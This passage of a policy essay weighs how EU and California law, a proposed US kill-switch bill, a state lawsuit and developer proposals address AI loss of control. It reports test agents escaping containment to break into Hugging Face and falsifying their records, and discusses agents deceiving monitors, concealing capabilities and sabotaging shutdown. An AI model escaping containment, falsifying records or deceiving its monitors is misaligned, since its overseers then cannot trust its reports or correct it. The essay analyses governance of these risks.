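Quarterly tests would still miss some problems. About eight weeks passed between the first sign of trouble at OpenAI and the discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If test days fell at random, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of a test during an episode of that length (8 weeks out of 13). Even then, the test would detect the behaviour only if it triggered it.

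Toner also writes that no existing policy would have required OpenAI to tell the public or any government about the break-in. She may be right, but European and Californian law come closer to requiring this than her article suggests.

### What the law already demands

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Other articles concern the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how developers can comply with those articles. California passed its own law, SB 53, in 2025.

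| | Article 14 | EU rules for the most capable models, with the code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |
| Testing | None in this article | Evaluations, and a report to the EU's AI Office before release | Developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks |
| Internal use | None | Risk assessment during development, for models meant for the EU market | Regular summaries of the risks, sent to the state |
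| Incident reports | None in this article | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

The European Commission's *Article 14* describes control in much the same terms as engineers do. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output, bring it to a safe halt and "remain aware" of automation bias.

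These rules are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The later date in the table is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. An agent that issues refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

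Article 14 would only partly help with false reports, because it lets a supervisor reject them but doesn't require a source of evidence independent of the system. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak defence, as the trial of physicians trained in AI suggests. The article is stricter about identifying people by their faces or other biometric data, and requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. But the law can waive this requirement for police and border officials, whose mistakes can deprive someone of their freedom. The article also leaves a gap around unknown abilities, because a developer can't explain limits that it hasn't found.

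The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists loss of control among four risks that developers must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other serious risks and consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. These requirements make the code the most direct attempt in current law to deal with unknown abilities and emergent behaviour.

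Signing the code is voluntary, as CSET explains. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still assess and reduce serious risks and show in some other way that it does so. Regulation 2026/1744 describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they create no presumption that a signatory has obeyed the law.

Developers write their own reports to the AI Office before releasing a model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes such a report as an account of the model, its risks and the measures against them. A regulator who reads only this report has no independent way to check it. The 2026 regulation provides a better check for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. The Office's officials may inspect premises, copy records and order a company to keep data and give access to its systems. A company that refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty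 of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

After a serious incident, signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). Deciding what counts as serious is difficult because the Act's definition depends on harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a break-in that people contain early may not qualify. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But the institute warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty with its purpose in mind. It cites two that came to light later, one involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and the other an Australian government health portal.

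The EU's requirements apply to models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover a prototype that the company never intends to release, however capable the prototype is.

**SB 53** covers internal use more explicitly. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must send California's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Summaries are normally due every three months, as in Toner's proposal, but the developer assesses the risks itself and may set another reasonable schedule. SB 53 requires no outside testing, only disclosure of how far outsiders were involved, so it is a weak safeguard against abilities that the developer has missed.

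SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In the Hugging Face break-in, nobody was injured and some agents falsified their records, but lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was "designed" to elicit that. If an agent wrongly reports that a backup exists, without intending to deceive, the law does not apply unless the result is a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

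### A legal power to shut AI down

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a more forceful measure, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, in the US House on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that sell access to a system if its training used more than $100 million of computing power and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to remain able to stop the system, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts, and they would have to report any incident within 15 days.

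If the Department of Homeland Security found that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to restrict or shut down the system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, technical data or an inspection.

Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the higher penalty is about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. For a company making $36.5 billion a year from its system, the penalty is a fifth of that daily revenue, so it might be worth paying for a while instead of obeying the order.

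The definition of an incident includes cases where a system sabotages a shutdown, pursues a goal that nobody intended, acts in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million, or conceals "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitor. The concealment category covers both hidden abilities and false reports of actions, but it is hard to apply. If it is read broadly, it could cover every agent that misleads a monitoring program about an unfinished review, and the department might receive thousands of reports. If it covers only deliberate concealment, someone must first distinguish deception from hallucination.

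A larger gap is that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the test was still running. The bill, which members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, might therefore not cover the break-in that prompted it.

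In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the term ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where its chances should be better because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be their fourth-ranking member.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken state laws such as SB 53. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep state laws where they protect people more. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

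### A lawsuit under existing law

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

In such a case, a company could defend itself by arguing that nobody expected the model to be able to do what it did. But in negligence cases, courts generally ask whether people could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. OpenAI was deliberately measuring how well its agents could hack, and Toner writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like this.

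Liability could also make companies more careful about false reports from AI agents, since relying on an agent's report without checking it may itself be negligent. But liability, like market pressure, does little to deter companies from risking a disaster that would cost more than they could pay.

### What developers propose

Companies also set rules for themselves. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that after the July incidents, Anthropic paused training and built a monitor that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. OpenAI promised better-isolated environments. These rules are voluntary, however, and some of the companies' leaders now ask for binding ones.

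In June, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent tests for four dangers, including loss of control. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules would let the government block or delay a release.

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

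This outline covers the period before release, unlike the June power to block releases. Outside testers might find abilities that the developer missed, and evaluators inside a company could read the original logs instead of relying on an agent's report or the company's summary of it. The power to block training is harder to use well because officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and forecasts of particular abilities are often wrong. A waiting period gives testers more time, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents were being trained and evaluated, not building a successor.

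Outside testing also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a US government centre, CAISI, must evaluate each model before release. CAISI can't block the release, and if it misses its deadline, the company may release the model anyway. The requirement therefore depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. The institute adds that, because there are roughly five leading developers, the government might get models assessed faster by doing the work itself than by creating a new industry of private assessors.

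OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick, from the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

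exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*]

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is useful because developers can forecast it much better than they can forecast scores on single tasks.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on this measure four days later and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he raised three objections:

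- **The measure misses much of what makes models capable.** For example, giving an agent better tools can help it finish a task without improving its prediction of text.
- **It is easy to game.** A developer could, for instance, lower the probability of every correct token from 0.5 to 0.25 and spread the rest thinly over many alternatives. Perplexity would double from 2 to 4, but the model's first choice would stay the same.
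- **It would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.** That training can add skills without improving text prediction, so a limit on perplexity would leave it free to grow.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but its objections don't depend on its motives. The third objection is especially important for control, because reinforcement learning is also the stage at which careless scoring can teach a model to cheat. Perplexity doesn't measure how truthfully an agent reports its actions. A model could also stay below the limit and still acquire the one skill it needs to get past a barrier. OpenAI's proposal would address unknown abilities only if the safeguards required at each limit did so.

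### The case for ordinary policymaking

Kapoor and Narayanan argued against exceptional powers in May, before most of these proposals appeared. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, lists three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people because of expected rather than past harm, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal government procedures, for example through an emergency declaration. The more marks a measure has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

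Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions on AI with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which took decades of diplomacy and inspections and were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to license releases and restrict openly available models. Its demands on developers would probably grow with each generation of models. They also recall that the US government once restricted encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, though encryption later became the basis of online banking.

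Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative, resilience, means paying for better defences in hospitals, schools and power grids, rewarding people who report security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures can also help against unknown abilities, whether the attacker is a person or an AI. They admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of work, which needs money and cooperation between many agencies.

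The argument is strongest against controls on misuse, its main subject. It applies less well to loss of control during internal use, where the developer runs the model itself and a rule for the developer therefore burdens the party most directly responsible. Since July 2026, the harm is also no longer merely expected. A bill that goes through Congress follows the normal process, although the Kill Switch Act would create emergency powers. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, quarterly reports on internal use need much less justification than a ban on releasing a model. Kapoor and Narayanan already support transparency rules and audits, and they place voluntary evaluations before release low on their scale.

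Klonick reaches a similar position because she distrusts what the companies say about powerful machines. She prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. She warns that a poor choice now would be hard to reverse, as happened with website cookie notices. The government already has something like a kill switch. She reports that in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. She also cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's concern that this power lacks due process.

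Her audits would address false reports well if auditors compared what agents and staff report with protected logs. They would help less with unknown abilities, because an auditor can confirm that a barrier is properly built, but whether it will hold depends partly on what the next model can do. A shutdown power would help less with false reports, but it can limit the damage from an ability that nobody foresaw, as long as someone notices in time and the model has no copies elsewhere. The two approaches are compatible, and Lieu's bill already includes incident reports and audits of compliance with shutdown orders.

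*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because waiting periods and government approval could help today's leaders stay ahead, and a large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a new rival can. Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses this by exempting small firms until their revenue reaches set thresholds. Toner and Klonick, neither of whom runs an AI company, also want outside scrutiny of internal work. The risk of capture is greater in details such as who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether they may publish a finding that the developer dislikes.
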